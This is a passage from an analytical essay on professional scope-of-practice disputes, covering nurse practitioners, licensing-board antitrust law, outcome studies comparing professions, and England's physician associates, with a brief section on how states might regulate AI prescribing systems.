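Organised medicine's first argument is that physicians train for longer. The AMA contrasts their 12,000 to 16,000 hours of clinical training with the 500 to 720 that a nurse practitioner completes. A nurse practitioner can treat most headaches, which are harmless, but physicians worry that someone with less training may not recognise the rare one caused by a bleed in the brain. They generally want nurse practitioners to work in physician-led teams, so that someone with the longer training is responsible for these cases. They also dispute that independent practice brings care to rural areas, since nurse practitioners often settle where doctors already work.

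In 2006 the AMA and other medical organisations founded the Scope of Practice Partnership, which helps state and specialty societies oppose scope bills, partly through grants. The Partnership amplified the Wisconsin society's call for physicians to press for the 2022 veto.

Nursing bodies reply that the hours are a poor measure because they leave out a nurse's earlier years on the wards and include a physician's training in surgery and other work that nurse practitioners aren't asking to do. A patient needs someone who does the task at hand well, and nurses cite studies that compare results directly. But the physicians' point has some force for new graduates, because not all of them have spent years on the wards. Utah's review office, which is not a medical lobby, was concerned enough about this to recommend a minimum.

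The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, has mostly taken the nurses' side. It can't strike down a state's practice act, so its staff send comments to legislators. Their 2014 policy paper, *Competition and the Regulation of Advanced Practice Nurses*, argues that requiring nurses to get a physician's agreement gives one group of competitors control over another's entry to the market, since the physician can refuse to sign or charge for signing. The staff expected such rules to raise prices, worsen shortages and discourage new kinds of clinic. They accepted that some restrictions protect patients, and asked legislators to check that each one addresses a real risk and goes no further than necessary.

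The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected. Its *FTC Releases Policy Paper on APRNs* (2014) calls the agency's involvement in state decisions a growing concern and describes the FTC's paper as focused on primary care. That focus matters because evidence about check-ups and blood-pressure pills is of little use in deciding who should give an anaesthetic.

Both sides also have money at stake. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, an economic study of wages and insurance claims, found that where nurse practitioners have more independence, they earn more and physicians earn less. Neither profession is therefore a neutral source on safety, although either could still be right. The study also found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up, which supports the FTC's prediction about prices.

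### When competitors sit on the board

Licensing boards have the strongest conflict of interest, because their members use state power over people who may be taking their customers. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015).

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. Non-dentists later offered the service at lower prices, and dentists complained to the state board. Most of the complaints were about price, and few mentioned harm. According to the legal database vLex, the board had eight members: six dentists elected by dentists, a hygienist elected by hygienists, and a consumer appointed by the governor. The practice act didn't mention teeth whitening, but the board decided for itself that whitening was dentistry. It sent at least 47 official letters telling the non-dentists and related businesses to stop and warning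 of criminal liability, according to the case summary on Midpage, another legal database. The non-dentists then left the market.

Federal antitrust law forbids competitors to band together to drive out a rival. It exempts the states, which may restrict competition as a matter of policy, and the board claimed this exemption as a state agency. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. A board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. *The State Action Doctrine*, a commentary by the law firm Troutman, quotes the majority's remark that, without such supervision, state officials "may well have been unaware" of the board's decision about teeth whitening.

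The majority observed that ethical standards and self-interest can blend in ways that even the people involved find hard to notice, so it didn't need to find that the dentists were cynical. A dentist may sincerely believe that whitening by untrained people is dangerous and also lose income to a mall kiosk that offers it. Active supervision therefore requires someone outside the market to review the substance of a decision, with the power to veto or change it. An official's unused power to step in isn't enough. The Court left open how much supervision is enough in other circumstances.

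Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented with two colleagues, thought the case should have ended once everyone agreed that the board was a state agency. The ruling still allowed North Carolina's legislature to reserve teeth whitening for dentists by statute. Most limits on nurse practitioners come from similar statutes, so antitrust law doesn't apply to them.

It's also unclear how best to reform a licensing board. Practitioners know things about the work that outsiders would miss, and bringing in outsiders may not change much. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* compared US medical boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that public oversight made no apparent difference to how often they disciplined doctors. Boards disciplined doctors more often if they were larger, had more staff or were organisationally independent of state government. Boards may behave differently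 when they decide who else can enter the market, but these findings suggest that a supervisor needs staff and time as well as a legal mandate.

### Organisation and money

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that these disputes recur because professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning recognised control over a kind of work. One profession's gain unsettles its neighbours, so nobody can understand the history of nursing without the history of medicine. Professions press their claims in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. Practice in the workplace often changes first, because people in a busy clinic do whatever needs doing and learn from whoever is beside them. In Missouri, physicians' standing orders for nurses were already common when the legislature rewrote the law in 1975, and the judges took this as a sign that legislators had meant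 to allow them.

Abbott described several ways a dispute between professions can end. One profession may take full control, one may work under the other, the two may divide the work, or one may keep only a right to advise. Nurse practitioners began under physicians and in many states now share the work with them. Abbott's account explains this sequence, but it doesn't predict which side will win in a given state or whether patients will be better off.

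Political spending seems to affect who wins. McMichael (2017), in *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation*, compared health professionals' political spending in state elections with the states' licensing laws. Where physicians' groups spent more, states were more likely to keep restrictions on nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Spending by hospital groups had the opposite effect. Hospitals employ nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and they gain when these cheaper staff can do more on their own. Nurses' groups had a smaller influence, and the groups that included physician assistants had almost none. The pattern fits the idea that groups spend to get the laws they want, but they may spend most where a fight is already under way, so it is hard to be sure how much the money itself changed.

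Historical evidence suggests that professional organisation, as well as money, influences which occupations are licensed. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. Across nine major occupations, the chance that a state regulated an occupation rose by over 20 percentage points within five years of a professional association being founded there. The paper also finds that competition from immigrant workers made regulation more likely. But states were also more likely to license occupations in which mistakes could seriously hurt customers, and tended to license them earlier. Self-interest and public safety both drove these laws, so a legislator can't dismiss a safety argument just because the people making it would profit. States seldom repealed licensing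 requirements, which is a reason to be careful about the first version.

### The parties to an AI system's role

Disputes over AI roles involve similar parties, but the newcomer may be much better funded. Nurse practitioners began as a small group with little money, while an AI company may already have investors and lobbyists. Hospitals may also side with the company if its product lets them employ fewer staff. In McMichael's study, political spending by hospitals was associated with looser scope-of-practice rules.

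Doctors, nurses and pharmacists stand to lose income and control. The AMA's policy that AI should be an assistive tool is, in Abbott's terms, a claim that the newcomer should work under the established profession. But clinicians also know about failures of care that no record shows. A pharmacist knows that some patients say they take lisinopril every day when they stopped weeks ago because it made them cough. When Utah's medical board objected to the state's AI prescribing pilot, it had both this kind of knowledge and a professional stake in the outcome. If a board controlled by practising physicians went further and ordered an AI company out of the market on its own authority, the company could cite the dental case.

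The company wants permission to sell its product, and it knows things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how often the software misreads an answer, which patients it passes to a doctor and what changed in the last update. Its staff can be as sincere as the dentists and still have the same trouble separating a safety judgement from a commercial one. A state that relies on the company's summary of its own results is therefore trusting a party with a financial interest in the decision.

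The office that runs a regulatory sandbox needs companies to apply and pilots to succeed, or it has little to show the legislature. So it may not be the neutral supervisor that the Supreme Court wanted, even though its staff don't sell health care. But it also sets the terms, so it can demand the raw logs, compare one company's results with another's and end a waiver. It may not know what to demand, though. An office with no pharmacist, for example, might never ask how the software handles a patient who has stopped taking the pills without telling anyone.

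A sunrise review could bring these kinds of knowledge together. The company would have to file its evidence, the affected professions would reply, and an agency that neither competes with the company nor depends on the pilot's success would assess the evidence and the replies. California has long used pilot projects to gather evidence about new roles for health workers before changing the law. For an AI system, the agency would also need to state which version it had reviewed and conduct another review when the company replaced that version. A waiver's end date needs as much attention as its start, as the case of New Jersey's nurses shows. If a waiver runs for years and then stops with a month's notice, patients who rely on it will need someone else to renew their prescriptions.

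## What happened to patients when tasks moved between professions

Nursing bodies tell legislators that patients do as well with a nurse practitioner as with a doctor, and they can cite randomised trials. Physicians' groups can cite a newer study from emergency departments, in which patients did slightly worse with nurse practitioners. Both sides may be reporting their evidence accurately, because the studies covered different tasks and different patients.

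It is hard to compare professions fairly because clinics don't assign patients at random. If the sickest people go to the doctors, more of the doctors' patients will die, even if the doctors provide excellent care. A randomised trial solves this by assigning patients by chance. Where nobody has run one, researchers can look for a quasi-experiment, in which an ordinary circumstance, such as a staff rota, happens to sort patients almost as fairly. Failing that, they adjust the results for differences in patients' recorded health, though the records may leave out differences that matter.

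### Trials in primary care

Mary Mundinger and colleagues published the best-known randomised trial of nurse practitioners in 2000. They randomly assigned 1,316 people, many of whom had come to the emergency room or urgent care centre of a New York hospital, to a primary care doctor or a nurse practitioner. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, the nurse practitioners ran an independent practice, could prescribe and admit patients to hospital, and had the same productivity requirements as the doctors.

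FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000) reported that after six months the researchers found no significant differences in health or use of services between patients of nurse practitioners and patients of physicians, and only small differences in satisfaction. Patients with high blood pressure had slightly lower readings if they saw a nurse practitioner. In an editorial published alongside the study, the physician Harold Sox still found the evidence that the two professions were interchangeable "far from convincing". California Healthline's *JAMA* reported that the AMA objected to the choice of patients, who were mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

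The AMA's objection has some merit. Healthy patients give a clinician few chances to miss something serious, and six months is too short for badly managed diabetes to cause kidney failure. A trial of this size might not include even one patient with the kind of rare, dangerous headache that physicians worry about.

A later review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, drew on more trials. *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) included 18 randomised trials, the oldest from 1967. Six came from the United Kingdom and only three from the United States. Some nurses saw every patient who walked in, some saw only urgent cases, and others looked after people with one chronic disease, such as diabetes.

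The reviewers concluded that nurses' patients probably did as well as doctors' patients or better. They probably had slightly lower blood pressure and slightly higher satisfaction. Nurses probably took longer over each consultation but wrote about as many prescriptions. In the eight trials that counted deaths, with 36,529 patients in total, about 4.8 of every 1,000 patients died under nurse-led care and 6.3 under doctor-led care. The reviewers had little confidence in that difference, partly because the trials varied so much, and even less in the evidence on costs.

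Two features of these trials limit what a legislature can conclude from them. In many of them the nurse could ask a doctor for help, so they are weaker evidence about nurses working alone. The nurses' training was also often unclear, or varied within a single trial, so the reviewers couldn't say what level of training gives the best results, which is what a licensing board most needs to know.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't establish safety

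Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Chance produces larger differences in small studies, so these studies tend to find "no significant difference" even when a real difference exists.

Non-inferiority is a more demanding finding. It means that the new option is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose a health service wants nurses to take over the renewal of blood-pressure drugs from doctors. When doctors do it, 5 patients in every 100 end up in an emergency department within six months. The service decides that it would accept up to 2 more per 100 in return for shorter waits. It could then run a trial of any of three sizes:

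| Patients in each group | Emergency visits with doctors | Emergency visits with nurses | Extra visits per 100 patients with nurses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3.8 fewer to 9.8 more |
| 4,000 | 200 | 220 | 0.5 | 0.5 fewer to 1.5 more |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.5 | 0.1 more to 0.9 more |

The confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data. In the smallest trial it includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant difference. But it also includes almost 10 extra visits per 100, enough to triple the doctors' rate. The difference in the middle trial is not significant either, but the whole interval lies below the margin of 2, so the nurses are non-inferior. In the largest trial the nurses' patients have significantly more visits, but the interval is again below the margin, so the nurses are still non-inferior.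 Judged by significance alone, the smallest trial would probably seem better for the nurses than the largest, but the largest shows that they are non-inferior and the smallest does not.

Somebody has to set the margin by deciding how many extra emergency visits a shorter wait is worth, because statistics can't settle that tradeoff. They have to decide before the results arrive, or the sponsor could pick a margin that the results happen to meet.

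The asthma results from Mundinger's trial show that finding no significant difference between nurses and doctors doesn't establish that their patients did equally well. *Effects of Physician-Nurse Substitution on Clinical Parameters*, a review that pooled several trials, lists lung-function readings for 107 of the nurses' patients and 64 of the doctors'. The nurses' patients could breathe out at an average of 297 litres a minute, and the doctors' patients at 292. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 38 litres a minute better with nurses to 28 worse, roughly a tenth of a typical reading in either direction.

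The result for deaths in Laurant and colleagues' review is more informative. Its confidence interval runs from 43 per cent fewer deaths with nurses to 3 per cent more. Nurses would have met a margin of 10 per cent more deaths if one had been set beforehand, though the variety of the trials would still be a reason for caution.

### Emergency departments

Primary care patients often arrive with a known condition, but most emergency patients arrive without a diagnosis, so the clinician has to work out quickly what is wrong. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen 2022, revised December 2025) compares nurse practitioners and physicians at this work. It uses records from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans and in December 2016 let nurse practitioners work without physician supervision. The main sample covers 1.1 million visits to 44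 emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020, in which patients saw one of 156 nurse practitioners or 1,348 physicians.

The departments gave the nurse practitioners younger and healthier patients than they gave the physicians, and these patients had better results before any adjustment for that difference. They left after 120 minutes on average, against 175 for the physicians' patients, and their care cost $813 rather than $978. In the month after the visit, 0.8 per cent of them had a preventable hospitalisation, meaning a hospital stay for a condition that good earlier care can usually keep under control, compared with 1.4 per cent of the physicians' patients.

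The staff rota made it possible to avoid this problem, because managers set it months ahead, when nobody can know who will fall ill on a given day. If a hospital has a nurse practitioner on duty one Tuesday morning and none on another, the patients who come in should be much the same on average, but more of them will see a nurse practitioner on the first morning. If that morning's patients do worse as a group, the most likely reason is the difference in who treated them.

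Suppose that with one more nurse practitioner on duty, 20 more patients in every 100 see one, and the average visit for all 100 lasts 3.6 minutes longer. The other 80 patients would have seen the same kind of clinician either way, so all 360 extra minutes come from the 20 who switched. The effect of switching is therefore 18 minutes per patient.

This method works only if the rota affects patients in no other way. Chan and Chen checked that patients' ages, illnesses and vital signs were similar however many nurse practitioners were on duty, and that the physicians on duty were similar too. They also found no sign that physicians worked differently when nurse practitioners were on duty. Their most persuasive check was to repeat the analysis, adjusting for 256 combinations of patient characteristics. The rota-based estimates barely changed, while the apparent advantage for nurse practitioners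 in the simple comparison shrank by more than half.

On the fair comparison, the nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 per cent longer (18 minutes) and their care cost 7 per cent more ($66). They also had more preventable hospitalisations, about one extra for every 400 patients, or 20 per cent above the average rate. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. About 12 patients in every 1,000 died in that time, and the confidence interval runs from 3.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 with nurse practitioners to 1.1 more. Even a million visits were too few to rule out a rise of almost a tenth in deaths.

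The nurse practitioners asked for more specialist opinions, ordered more X-rays and CT scans, and prescribed fewer opioids and more antibiotics. Chan and Chen see this as a reasonable way to work when less sure of the diagnosis, since leaving a dangerous infection untreated is usually worse than giving an unnecessary antibiotic. Even so, more of the nurse practitioners' patients came back with infections.

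The difference in cost also depended on how complex the cases were. Nurse practitioners added 12 per cent to the cost of care in the most complex quarter of cases, and 25 per cent for the most severe diagnoses, such as heart attacks and kidney failure. The difference was smaller in simpler cases, and Chan and Chen suggest that their results fit the earlier trials in primary care. However, the results for preventable hospitalisations make it harder to conclude that nurse practitioners are as safe as physicians with simpler cases, because nurse practitioners raised these hospitalisations among the less complex cases. They had no significant effect on them in the most complex quarter and reduced them for the most severe diagnoses, perhaps because they had already admitted so many of those patients to hospital.

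The difference in length of stay was about half as large among clinicians who had seen about 108 more patients with the same diagnosis. The difference in preventable hospitalisations didn't shrink with experience, so practice may not make up for everything that longer training provides.

Costs varied far more among clinicians within each profession than between the two professions. Chan and Chen estimated each clinician's effect on the total cost of a case, including later preventable hospital stays. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would have lower costs per case than a randomly chosen physician 38 per cent of the time. Within each profession, a clinician at the 75th percentile of cost added around $900,000 a year compared with one at the 25th, about three times the average gap between the professions. The hospitals seem to have made no use of these differences, since the better clinicians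 in each profession got neither harder cases nor higher pay.

Nursing and physician groups have predictably disagreed about the study. The Emergency Nurses Association said in 2022 that it had concerns about the method, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. The AMA's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* praises the method and notes that the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, has now published the paper. The departments studied had to keep at least one physician on duty at all times, so the study doesn't cover a nurse practitioner running a rural emergency room alone at night.

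Chan and Chen calculate that moving a quarter of the VHA's emergency cases from physicians to nurse practitioners would cost about $129 million more a year, even after the saving on wages. If the nurse practitioners took only the least complex quarter of cases, the extra cost would fall to about $29 million. These figures are uncertain, and they assume that a physician is available. The calculation changes if the alternative to a nurse practitioner is a long wait, and Chan and Chen accept that hiring nurse practitioners to shorten queues may still be worthwhile.

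Newer evidence from the VHA's primary care clinics is more favourable to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Currie and Zhang (2025), in *Doing More with Less*, used the VHA's nearly random assignment of veterans to primary care clinicians. According to Chan and Chen, they found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than physicians. But their data end in February 2017, so nearly all of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were working under physicians' supervision or oversight. Outcomes here too depended on the individual clinician. Veterans whose clinician was one standard deviation better at mental health care had a 3.8 per cent lower risk of death over the next three years.

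### Prescribing to older patients

A 2023 study led by Johnny Huynh, with David Studdert as senior author, compared how often nurse practitioners and primary care physicians prescribed drugs on the Beers Criteria, a list of drugs that are often too risky for people over 65, to older Medicare patients. It used data from 2013 to 2019 in 29 states where nurse practitioners could prescribe. After adjustment, the rate was 1.66 per 100 prescriptions for the 23,669 nurse practitioners and 1.68 for the 50,060 physicians (HealthDay, 2023).

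With so many clinicians, the match can't be due to a small sample. The measure is narrow, though. It detects prescriptions for drugs on a list of risky ones, but not missed diagnoses, drugs that patients needed and never got, or harm caused by the prescriptions. *Potentially inappropriate medication prescribing by nurse practitioners and physicians* (2021) supports the same conclusion or one slightly more favorable to nurse practitioners, who started patients on fewer such drugs than physicians did.

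The averages also hide differences among individual prescribers. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Nurse Practitioners Prescribing Medication for Older Patients*, nurse practitioners were over-represented among both the best prescribers and the worst. Prescribing also varied much more between states than between the two professions within any one state. The researchers argue that regulators would do better to find and help the poor prescribers in every profession than to keep debating whether nurse practitioners should prescribe at all.

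### One clinician's performance and a law's effect

Most of these studies compare outcomes for patients treated by different kinds of clinicians. A legislature has to predict how changing the law would affect everyone in the state, and that effect can be the opposite of what the comparison suggests.

Suppose 1,000 people in a county have depression. Doctors treat 400 of them, and 60 per cent of those recover. The other 600 get no treatment, and 30 per cent of them recover anyway. That makes 420 recoveries. Now the state lets nurse practitioners treat depression on their own, and 50 per cent of their patients recover, a slightly lower rate than the doctors'. At that same rate, recoveries in the county rise to 480 if the nurse practitioners take on 300 people who had no treatment before, but fall to 400 if clinics use them to replace doctors for 200 existing patients.

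Chan and Chen also note that the results of research on scope-of-practice laws depend on how work moves between the professions. They describe the findings as varied and somewhat mixed. Alexander and Schnell (2019) found evidence of better access to mental health care and better outcomes. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that people used more care, with some evidence that its quality improved. Stange (2014), however, found that a larger supply of nurse practitioners made very little difference to access or prices.

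Alexander and Schnell's finding is useful because many people with mental illness get no care at all, as in the first version of the county. But a clinic can't use it to judge whether a nurse practitioner treats depression as well as a psychiatrist. The Cochrane review of primary care doesn't help either, because it excluded mental health problems.

### Anaesthetics

Medicare used to pay for an anaesthetic given by a nurse anaesthetist only if a surgeon or an anaesthesiologist (a physician who specialises in anaesthesia) supervised. From November 2001, state governors could opt out of this rule, and 14 had done so by 2005. *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) analysed 481,440 surgical hospital stays between 1999 and 2005, from a 5 per cent sample of Medicare patients.

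They compared the odds of dying in hospital, adjusting for age, sex, race and the complexity of the procedure. Anaesthesiologists working alone in states that kept the rule serve as the baseline of 1:

| Who gave the anaesthetic | States that kept the rule | Opt-out states, before opting out | Opt-out states, after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologist alone | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Nurse anaesthetist alone | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
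| Both together | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Dulisse and Cromwell found no statistically significant change in deaths after states opted out, and recommended that Medicare drop the supervision rule everywhere. One reason to hesitate is that, in the table, patients of anaesthesiologists working alone had odds of dying a fifth lower in the opt-out states even before those states opted out, so the rule can't explain the difference. Many of these states are rural, and rural hospitals send their most difficult operations to big cities. If the adjustment missed this difference between states, it may also have missed differences between the patients who went to nurses and those who went to physicians.

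Opting out also seems to have changed practice very little. Nurse anaesthetists working alone handled 17.6 per cent of surgical cases in the opt-out states in 1999 and 22.5 per cent in 2005. In the other states their share rose by about the same amount, from 7 to 12 per cent. Opting out let hospitals use unsupervised nurses without losing Medicare payments, but didn't oblige them to. Where the supervision rule remained, a surgeon could be the supervisor, and surgeons mostly leave the anaesthetic to whoever is giving it. If opting out changed little in the operating theatre, it is unsurprising to find no effect on patients.

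The overall death rate is a crude measure of an anaesthetist's work. Suppose that 300 of every 10,000 surgical patients die in hospital and that the anaesthetic kills only one of them. If unsupervised work doubled the risk from the anaesthetic, the total would rise from 300 to 301, and a study of this size would not detect the difference. Small studies also cannot reliably measure the rate of such rare deaths. If a nurse anaesthetist has given 300 anaesthetics without losing a patient, the true death rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 anaesthetics without a death.

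The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Summary of research studies comparing anesthesia professionals* (2015) notes that the nurse anaesthetists' association funded the study, and argues that the study didn't allow enough for how sick the patients were. It also warns, correctly, that it is much easier to find "no difference" than to find a difference.

*Physician anaesthetists versus non-physician providers of anaesthesia for surgical patients* (Lewis, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), another Cochrane review, covers six non-randomised studies with more than 1.5 million patients. Some studies found fewer deaths when nurses worked alone, some found more, and others found no difference. The reviewers doubted the accuracy of hospital billing records and suspected that funding might have influenced some of the results. They concluded that the evidence could not establish whether either kind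 of provider was better.

The anaesthesiologists' society nevertheless announced the review under the title *Nurse anesthetist care not equal to physician anesthesiologist led care* (2014). It correctly told readers that the reviewers had found no scientific evidence that nurse anaesthetists' care was as safe, but they hadn't found good evidence that it was less safe either. "No harm found" and "not equal" both present a lack of good evidence as a conclusion. Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally*, a later review, found only five relevant studies of anaesthesia worldwide, with conflicting results.

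### Laser treatment for glaucoma

Optometrists examine eyes and prescribe glasses, and in Oklahoma they may also perform some laser procedures that most states leave to ophthalmologists, who are physicians. One of these, laser trabeculoplasty, treats glaucoma by helping fluid drain from the eye, lowering the pressure inside it. In a 2016 study, Joshua Stein and colleagues used Medicare claims to compare how often the two professions had to repeat the procedure. Optometrists' patients needed at least one more session in 35.9 per cent of treated eyes, compared with 15.1 per cent for ophthalmologists' patients. After adjustment, an eye treated by an optometrist was almost three times as likely to need another session at any given time.

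The researchers advised legislators to be cautious until someone could explain the gap. It might reflect poor technique or a different routine, since a clinician can treat half of the drainage tissue in one session and the rest on another day. Insurance claims record the second session but not the pressure in the eye or whether the patient's sight got worse. Funding may also have influenced the study. Schuman, Cantor and Heuer mention in an article for the ophthalmologists' academy that the academy gave the study a grant. As with the nurse anaesthetists, the findings favoured the profession that funded the research.

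In Britain, by contrast, a 2024 study at several centres compared optometrists and ophthalmologists who performed a newer form of the same treatment. Review Education Group's *In UK, SLTs by Optometry as Safe and Effective as Those Done* reports that their outcomes were similar and that the researchers recommended the arrangement, with appropriate training and oversight. This study wasn't randomised either, so the optometrists may have had easier patients. But the contrast suggests that training and supervision for a procedure matter at least as much as the practitioner's profession.

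Optometrists also argue that widening their scope would improve access to care because there are too few ophthalmologists to meet the need. Courtney Francis and colleagues examined Medicare claims from 2016 to 2020 in Oklahoma, Kentucky and Louisiana, all of which had widened optometrists' scope to include laser procedures. The change did not reduce patients' travel times, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Expanding optometrist scope of practice did not reduce travel times*. Even if optometrists were excellent at the procedures, travel times might not fall if, for instance, they worked in the same towns as the ophthalmologists.

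### What the evidence supports, by type of task

The evidence for moving work to nurses is strongest for chronic conditions and ordinary urgent complaints in primary care. A legislature that lets trained nurses manage a patient's lisinopril can cite randomised trials from several countries, provided the nurses can consult a doctor when something looks unusual. It would have much less evidence for letting them work without access to a doctor. On the choice of drug alone, the prescribing data give no reason to treat nurse practitioners differently from physicians, but they do justify checking individual records in both professions.

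Undiagnosed emergency patients are harder to hand over to another profession. Physicians do better with them on average, but some hospitals might accept the difference to shorten a queue. Those hospitals should keep a physician on site, because the VHA always had one, and shouldn't assume that handing over only the simple cases removes the risk. They could probably gain more by finding their weakest clinicians in either profession.

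The studies of anaesthetics don't settle whether nurse anaesthetists should be supervised, because serious harm is too rare and the patients differ too much. Legislators have to rely on weaker grounds, such as how the two professions train and whether a rural hospital would have to stop performing surgery if it couldn't use a nurse anaesthetist alone. For laser treatment and similar procedures, it seems sensible to approve particular programmes, each with its own training, supervision and follow-up, rather than whole professions, because the same profession got different results in different places.

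None of this shows whether widening a profession's scope of practice will get care to more people. That depends on where the newly authorized practitioners work and whom they treat, so a state that widens scope to improve access needs to measure access afterwards.

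## England's physician associates: a role expanded, then restricted

England's National Health Service (NHS) hired thousands of physician associates without collecting enough evidence on how their patients fared to judge the role's effects. In 2025, the government had to decide how far to restrict the role.

### Growth without a national definition

A physician associate in Britain usually has a science degree and two years of further training. The role came from the United States, where a doctor devised it in the mid-1960s for former Navy medics. *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025), which the government commissioned, dates the first associates in the NHS to 2002. They had trained in America because no British university yet taught the course. Anaesthesia associates, the equivalent role in operating theatres, followed in 2004.

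The health department published a competency framework in 2006, and a voluntary register opened in 2011. Neither set a legal limit on what associates could do. Such a framework describes what a newly qualified associate should be able to do, without specifying what work a hospital must not assign them.

That mattered little while there were few associates. In June 2015, when general practices in England employed fewer than 20, the health secretary promised them 1,000. National funding later helped practices hire associates, and by June 2024 they employed the equivalent of more than 2,000 full-time associates. The number in hospitals rose from about 100 in 2015 to over 1,600 in March 2025. Hospitals still had more than 40 resident doctors (doctors in postgraduate training) for every associate, but the associates were concentrated in certain hospitals and in areas that struggled to recruit.

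In 2023 an NHS workforce plan proposed a fivefold increase in associates. By then the pandemic and strikes had left gaps in doctors' rotas, and some employers filled them with associates. Leng found the employers' reasoning unclear and thought it was probably just practical, with doctors expected to supply any missing expertise. But associates could neither prescribe nor order X-rays, so an associate filling a doctor's slot had to find a doctor to sign prescriptions and X-ray requests for patients that doctor might never have examined.

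### When patients don't know who is treating them

Emily Chesterton, 30, died in November 2022 from a blood clot in her lungs. She had gone to her general practice twice with calf pain and breathlessness and seen the same physician associate each time. The coroner concluded she should have gone straight to a hospital emergency unit, where she would probably have survived. Her parents said she had thought she was seeing a doctor.

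Relatives of patients who died told Leng that this confusion had contributed to the deaths. They said they would have sought more help if they had known that no doctor was involved. Patients and their families are often the last people who can catch a mistake, but they have less reason to seek a second opinion if they believe they have already seen a doctor. Nobody can say how many of them would have acted differently, and grief may affect how relatives remember events. Still, telling patients who is treating them takes little effort and might prevent such deaths.

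The job title probably added to patients' confusion. The first associates in Britain were called physician assistants, and the name changed only in 2014. The NHS also employed experienced doctors known as associate specialists, so a patient could hardly tell from the word "associate" whether someone had been to medical school.

In December 2024 the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, began to regulate physician associates too. Many doctors thought that sharing a regulator would further blur the difference between the two roles. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, went to the Court of Appeal over whether the GMC should call both groups "medical professionals" (*R (British Medical Association) v General Medical Council*, Medical Law Reports, 2026).

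The GMC also declined to set hard limits on associates' scope of practice. Chesterton's parents and a campaign group, Anaesthetists United, challenged that decision in the High Court and lost in September 2025. Healthcare Management's *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs* reports that the judge found it rational for the GMC to follow the model it uses for doctors, since hard limits could stop associates from doing work they were competent to do. Doctors' licences are just as general, but doctors have had far longer to learn the limits of their competence, and hospitals have had far longer to learn what to expect of them.

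### What the Leng Review could find out

The government commissioned the review in November 2024. By then, people regularly described the debate as "toxic" and there were reports of bullying at work. Leng's team had to establish whether the two roles were safe and effective.

King's College London searched the published research, and an open call brought in unpublished studies and local audits. Two reviewers scored the quality of each item. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, searched coroners' warnings, whistleblowers' files and the national system for reporting safety incidents. The team also surveyed 8,558 frontline staff, held three focus groups with patients, convened expert panels, and visited hospitals and general practices.

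*The Leng review* found no compelling evidence that physician associates in general practice were either safe or unsafe. Their patients had fewer hospital admissions, but that could mean good care or missed illness. Most hospital research came from emergency departments and compared associates with doctors in their second year after medical school. The safety studies were small and inconclusive. There was no published research on the safety of anaesthesia associates, only poor-quality local audits.

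The incident data were mixed. Coroners named physician associates in more warnings than expected, but associates were involved in fewer "never events", which are serious errors that proper precautions should always prevent, such as operating on the wrong side of the body. Both counts may be misleading, because many never events happen during surgery, where associates do little of the work, and coroners may have become more likely to mention the role once it was in the news.

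Doctors also told the review that supervisors regularly caught potential incidents before they harmed anyone. If so, a good safety record may reflect the work of both the associate and the supervisor, and it can't be used to predict what would happen when the supervisor was busy. The same problem would arise with an AI system if a clinician corrected its drafts before anyone counted the errors.

The survey recorded opinions, and associates were much more likely than doctors to think particular tasks suitable for associates.

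### Two reviews in the BMJ

Two research reviews published in the BMJ, a British medical journal, in 2025 reached different conclusions, mostly because they covered different countries. Greenhalgh and McKee (2025), in *Physician associates and anaesthetic associates in UK*, considered only British research since 2015. They found 52 papers, 29 of which met their standard for quality and relevance. None reported a randomised trial comparing associates with other staff, and none examined safety incidents. Only one study, of four associates, had a doctor assess their clinical competence by watching them work.

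Greenhalgh and McKee concluded tentatively that physician associates could help on hospital wards and in emergency departments if they were supervised and given low-risk work. Associates seemed to struggle in general practice, where they worked more independently, saw a wider mix of patients and were harder to supervise. The review found no evidence that they added value there. It also warned against treating the lack of recorded safety incidents as evidence of safety, since hardly anyone had looked for such incidents.

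Nicola Cooper and colleagues reviewed the international research, most of it American, and were more positive about associates who worked under direct supervision with patients who already had a diagnosis. They found that these associates provided care comparable to doctors'. The evidence was limited and uncertain when patients were undiagnosed or supervision was more distant.

The British review found that little was known about physician associates. The international review suggests that they can do a fairly narrow job well. American results may not carry over to England, though, because American physician assistants can prescribe and hospitals there have employed them for decades. The evidence is weakest for letting associates assess undiagnosed patients without close supervision, and neither review found good support for it.

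### The new limits

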